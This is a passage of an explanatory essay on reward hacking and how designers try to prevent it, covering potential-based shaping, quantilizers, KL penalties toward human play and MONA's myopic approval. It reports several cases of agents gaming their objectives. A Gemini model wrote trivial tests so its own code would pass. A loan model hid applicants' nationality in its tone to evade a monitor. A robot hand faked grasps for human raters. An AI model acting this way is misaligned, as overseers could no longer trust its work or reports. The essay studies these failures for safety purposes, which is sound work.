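where γ is the discount factor. The program earns points when it reaches a promising state and pays them back when it leaves. If the potential is zero wherever the game can end, everything cancels over a whole game except the potential of the starting state. Every plan from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best plan stays the best.

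In the coin game, a designer could give the position behind the gate a potential of 5 and every other position 0. Going through the gate then adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward, and leaving with the chest's coins subtracts 5. The gate now brings −1 + 4.5 = 3.5 immediately and the chest brings 5 − 5 = 0, so the total is still 3.5. But a program that looks only one move ahead will now choose the gate over the path, so the hint makes a good sacrifice easier to find.

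It does nothing about the pit, which still scores 4. Shaping of this kind preserves the best policy under the original objective, even when that policy is best only because the objective is faulty. The ten-coin penalty for dying works because it changes which plan is best.

Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary. Unless the designer knows more about the game, any other change except rescaling all the rewards may make the best policy worse. They traced some well-known shaping bugs to rewards that didn't come from a potential.

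A potential is in effect a first guess. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a program with these extra rewards learns in the same way as one that starts with the potentials built into its estimates. The guess may not help much. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a humanoid robot learned only slightly faster with this kind of shaping than with the ordinary kind, although it coped much better when the researchers changed the size of the extra rewards.

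### One patch at a time

When an agent has already found a fault in its reward, the designer can try to patch it. A small change was enough for the *Pokémon Red* agent that stayed in the first town because the moving flowers kept earning it rewards. Whidden raised the amount by which a screen had to differ from earlier ones to earn a reward, and the agent began exploring the rest of the map.

This worked because moving water and flowers change the screen less than a new place does, so a single threshold could separate them. But a small change that matters, like a door opening, may also fall below the threshold and stop earning a reward. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that registered only the presence of flowers, not their exact appearance, wouldn't have had the problem, though they add that it might find another endless source of novelty.

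The *StarCraft II* agents that let enemy shields recharge so they could shoot them down again resemble the bicycle rider, because they earned points for damage and lost none when the damage disappeared. With a potential equal to the current damage on enemy units, the agents would have lost those points as the shields recovered.

The same project ran into another problem that no potential would have solved. The agents learned to leave the area in which the researchers' software controlled them. *StarCraft II*'s built-in program then took over the units and fought quite well. The rewards went up, and the researchers thought training was going as planned until they watched the battles. They fixed the problem by changing what happened at the boundary.

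Dharna and colleagues say the agents did this after the shield trick had been patched, which would make it a good example of one repair leading to the next loophole. But Jakob Foerster, who supplied the story, places it in the first experiments, before the team had added any shaping rewards. If he is right, the objective may have had no fault to patch, because handing command to a better general is a sensible way for an army to win. The researchers wanted the agents to learn to fight, but neither the reward nor the software required it.

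In a hide-and-seek experiment from 2020, removing one foolish-looking trick left the agents free to find both good ideas and new bugs. In early versions the playing field had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards behind it for ever. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for straying beyond them. The hiders then learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, and the seekers learned to climb over with ramps, which was the kind of invention the researchers had hoped for. Later the seekers discovered that they could ride on top of a moving box, because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders found an angle at which they could push the ramps out through the wall.

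Patches can also remove good moves. In a standard test for two-legged robots, the simulation restarts whenever the robot's body drops below a certain height, so that training time isn't wasted on thrashing on the floor. Batra and colleagues, whose story is also in the collection, removed this rule while looking for different ways to walk. The robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, its feet hardly touching the ground. The rule does no harm if the robot has to walk, but it excludes a workable solution if the robot only has to get across the room.

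### Choosing among the things people do

A designer who doesn't know what the objective leaves out can still use the fact that people mostly avoid disasters. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed doing this with a method called a quantilizer. Her example of the danger is a program that has to make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash, according to the abstract quoted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015).

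A quantilizer starts from a record of what people do, ranks it by the objective and keeps the top fraction q. It then picks at random from that fraction, so common choices within it remain more likely than rare ones. Since it spreads its choice over a share q of human behaviour, it can make any given choice at most 1/q times as often as people do:

probability of a choice ≤ human probability / q

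The same factor limits harm. If people cause an average of C units of some harm that the objective doesn't count, the quantilizer causes at most C/q units on average, even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is.

In the coin game, 95 of the 100 recorded players took the path and 5 took the gate. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps the ten best games by the coin count, five through the gate and five along the path. It therefore makes the good move, taking the gate, half the time, which is ten times as often as the players did. It averages 2.75 by the real aim of the game, compared with about 2.1 for the players. It never makes the foolish move of jumping into the pit, because nobody in the record did.

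The result changes if one of the players on the path jumps into the pit instead. That game has the highest coin count, so it is among the ten best, and the quantilizer now jumps one time in ten. This is exactly the limit, ten times the players' rate of one in a hundred. The quantilizer's average falls to 1.95, slightly below the players' average of just under 2. With q = 0.01 it would jump every time.

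The limit also weakens quickly if the program applies the rule to each move separately. At q = 0.1, each move can be ten times as likely as in human play, so a particular sequence of 50 moves could be up to 10⁵⁰ times as likely, which in practice is no limit. To keep the guarantee, the quantilizer has to choose among whole plans or games.

If people would make a brilliant move like move 37 once in 10,000 times, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would play it at most once in 1,000 times. For the program to play it every time, the designer would have to lower q to 0.0001, and then harms that the objective leaves out could be 10,000 times as common as in human play. The quantilizer treats the rare brilliant move and the rare disaster alike because it relies only on the human record and an objective that may rank both highly.

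### A price for unusual moves

A gentler method is to let the program choose any move but charge it for departing from human play. The program maximises the average value of its moves minus λ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. The best it can do is to choose each move with a probability proportional to

prior × exp(value / λ)

where the prior is the probability that a person would make the move. A very large λ gives pure imitation, and a λ close to zero gives an ordinary maximiser.

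A familiar move with a prior of one half starts with 5,000 times the weight of a rare move with a prior of 1 in 10,000. The two moves have equal weight when exp(lead / λ) = 5,000, where the lead is how much more valuable the rare move is than the familiar one, so the rare move needs a lead of about 8.5 λ.

In the example, move 37 gave AlphaGo a 56% chance of winning and the familiar next-best move gave it 55%. With λ = 0.01, the program would play the familiar move about 1,800 times for every time it played move 37. With λ = 0.001, the lead of one percentage point is ten times λ, and the program would play move 37 more than four times as often as the familiar move. A designer who wants to keep small but real improvements therefore has to set λ very low.

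When the penalty is small, the program has little protection against its errors. If it overrates a rare move by 20 percentage points, then even with λ = 0.01 it will choose that move almost every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would play it at most once in 1,000 times, however high the estimate. KataGo's estimates for its doomed rings of stones were wrong by far more than 20 points, so a penalty like this would probably have done little to prevent a bad move in such a position.

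In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) object more generally that a move's distance from human play has no direct connection with how dangerous the move is or how hard it is to check. If one player in a hundred goes through the gate backwards and one in a hundred jumps into the pit, the program gets the same penalty for either. They also think it is hard to choose how strong the penalty should be, especially if nobody can tell when the program is exploiting a fault. They say much the same about choosing q and the human record for quantilizers.

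AlphaGo also had a human prior, but the advantage it gave familiar moves shrank as the search ran more trials. Under the KL penalty, a rare move must outscore a familiar one by the same margin after a million trials as after a hundred.

A penalty for departing from human play has worked well in games where the aim is to play well and still resemble a person. Athul Paul Jacob and others tested it in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2022). In chess and Go, search with the penalty played better than pure imitation and predicted human moves more accurately. In Diplomacy without talking, it predicted human moves about as well as imitation and was much stronger. So a program can gain a good deal of strength by departing only a little from human play. But pure imitation is a weak standard of comparison, and we can't tell from these results how many strong, unfamiliar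 moves the penalty removed.

A later chess program, Allie, also draws its prior from people, but it uses ordinary tree search instead of an explicit penalty. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained it on 91 million online games between people, starting from the weights of GPT-2, an older language model. It predicted 55.7% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for the best earlier program built for the purpose. It runs about 50 search trials per move on average, and more in positions where a person would think longer. Zhang and colleagues tested several versions against 2,412 people in 7,483 games. The version with this search came within 49 rating points of its opponents' strength on average, and it was competitive with players at grandmaster level.

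That is a very strong player, but the best chess programs are far stronger than any person. The gap isn't a fair measure of how much human data weakens a program, because Zhang and colleagues wanted Allie to match its opponents and gave it very little time to search. With 50 trials, a move that people make once in 10,000 times would almost never be tried unless all the familiar moves looked bad. Allie probably plays very few moves that baffle experts, which is what people want from a training partner.

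Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions of Diplodocus to play Diplomacy, named "High" and "Low" for the range of λ each used. Both did well against people in the tournament, so the human prior didn't prevent strong play. Because their scores were almost the same, the comparison doesn't show which range of λ is better.

### Approval before the outcome

Both of these methods use what people do. People can often see that a move is good even when they wouldn't have thought of it, and *MONA* makes use of this. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinarily, training scores a move by its reward now plus the rewards that actually follow. Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, drop the later rewards and have an overseer estimate how useful the move will be:

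score = reward now + approval

The overseer decides whether to approve a move without seeing how it turns out. The program can still carry out a long plan, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. It gains nothing by setting up a trick that only works later.

In the coin game, an overseer who knows that the pit is deadly will refuse to approve the jump. If the overseer also knows about the chest, they give the gate an approval of 4.5, and it scores 3.5 as before. Otherwise the approval is 0, the gate scores −1 and the program takes the path, because MONA keeps only the sacrifices that the overseer understands.

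The clearest of the three experiments takes place on a four-by-four grid. An agent has to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The agent gains 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. It can push one box in front of the camera and then put both into the hole. If blocking the camera takes 15 extra steps, the agent loses 0.15 points and gains another 1. Like a good sacrifice in chess, this accepts a small loss for a larger gain, and the agent finds it with the same arithmetic.

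Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives figures from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for a version with a neural network:

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

This is the best case for MONA, because the approval came from a computed policy that solves the intended task perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues also added random errors to the approval and let the agent consider rewards several steps ahead. When the approval was less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but if it looked too far ahead, it went back to blocking the camera.

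The other two experiments each had two steps and used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. Another copy of the model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model had learned to cheat. Asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA on the same feedback earned less reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

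The remaining experiment used invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues arranged the correct answers so that they always matched nationality but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an honest model could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with MONA averaged about 0.4, and the model trained in the ordinary way averaged more.

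The ordinary model had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. It described the same income and expenses more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same.

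MONA's protection depends on the overseer not using results to decide what to approve. In another version of the loan experiment, approval depended on whether a fixed copy of the model made the right decision when given the summary. The model in training learned to pass the nationality to that copy, so the trick returned even under MONA.

Real overseers will also be worse than a perfect policy on a small grid. Heath tried to replace that policy with an overseer that had learned from examples of intended behaviour and cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that mostly fails has little chance to cheat. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and usually only one run per setting. Longer training could restore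 the agent's ability to do the task or bring back the cheating, and Heath didn't test which.

MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step. For instance, the programming model could pass its tests by writing down the expected answers one by one. In an older experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, people judged short videos of a robot hand learning to grasp objects. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. An overseer who can't judge depth would approve that step in advance just as readily. The researchers who ran the experiment added visual cues that made distance easier to see.

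Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that move 37 "would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA", because the foresight behind it surprised people. The experts watching in 2016 thought it was a mistake, so experts asked to rate it beforehand would presumably have given it a low mark. In Go, an overseer could use a stronger predictor such as KataGo, which rates the move highly. But someone would then have to trust KataGo, which can misjudge groups of stones that form a ring.

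MONA can still exceed human strength. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval ratings correctly reflect how well an expert would do after each move, a program that always takes the best-rated move does at least as well as the expert by the same objective. It can do better because judging a move is easier than finding it. But it loses the moves that even a careful judge would reject. Farquhar and colleagues thought this loss wasn't worth accepting for the systems of 2025, whose mistakes they thought people could still detect and patch, so they recommended MONA only for special cases and for much more capable systems later.

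### Do simpler designs make more odd moves?

The 2013 commenter claimed that the simpler and more elegant a maximiser's design is, the more likely it is to do obviously stupid things. If so, adding human knowledge should make the odd moves rarer. Diplodocus seems to be a counterexample. It learned from human games and was penalised for departing from them, yet it built fleets for Germany and abandoned England. Dharna and colleagues say this is surprising partly because of its human training.

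This is less surprising given where Diplodocus used human knowledge. It considered only orders that its networks rated as likely, which ruled out a lot of nonsense. But when it chose its own final orders, λ was tiny, so the penalty for rare moves was very small and a rare move needed only a slightly higher estimated value to be chosen. Diplodocus was then close to a plain maximiser choosing from a sensible list.

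A series of sensible moves can also add up to a very strange plan. Suppose a program gives ten orders in a row, each of which people would give one time in five. If the choices are independent, people would produce the whole series about once in ten million tries. Yet to be chosen over an order that people give half the time, each of these orders needs a lead of only about 0.9 λ. In Diplomacy, building a fleet is normal, but experts were struck by what Germany did with its fleets over several turns. Playfun had the same problem on a smaller scale, because its prior covered ordinary button presses but not whether a jump would clear the pit.

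The claim is weaker when applied to objectives. Playfun's objective combined dozens of orderings of memory locations but ignored the number of lives left. BisqBot's objective was much simpler but counted dying as bad. BisqBot got much further in *Super Mario Bros.*, though it also had other advantages.

The camera experiment comes closer to a controlled test, because Farquhar and colleagues kept the grid and the rewards the same and changed how many steps ahead the agent was trained to look. The agent did the task as intended when trained to look one step ahead, the simplest setting, but blocked the camera when trained to look far enough ahead. So a simple maximiser with a good judge of its moves behaved better than a more far-sighted one with the same judge.

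The part of the claim about filters holds up. A program that considers every legal move without marking down unfamiliar ones will find more moves that people have ruled out, both good and bad. Simple programs often lack such filters, though a complicated program with weak filters can behave similarly. To measure the effect, somebody could train several copies of Diplodocus with steadily larger penalties for unfamiliar orders and have experts count the odd orders without knowing which copy gave them. A strong program could then play on from each odd order and from a normal alternative, to find out how many of the odd ones were worth keeping.
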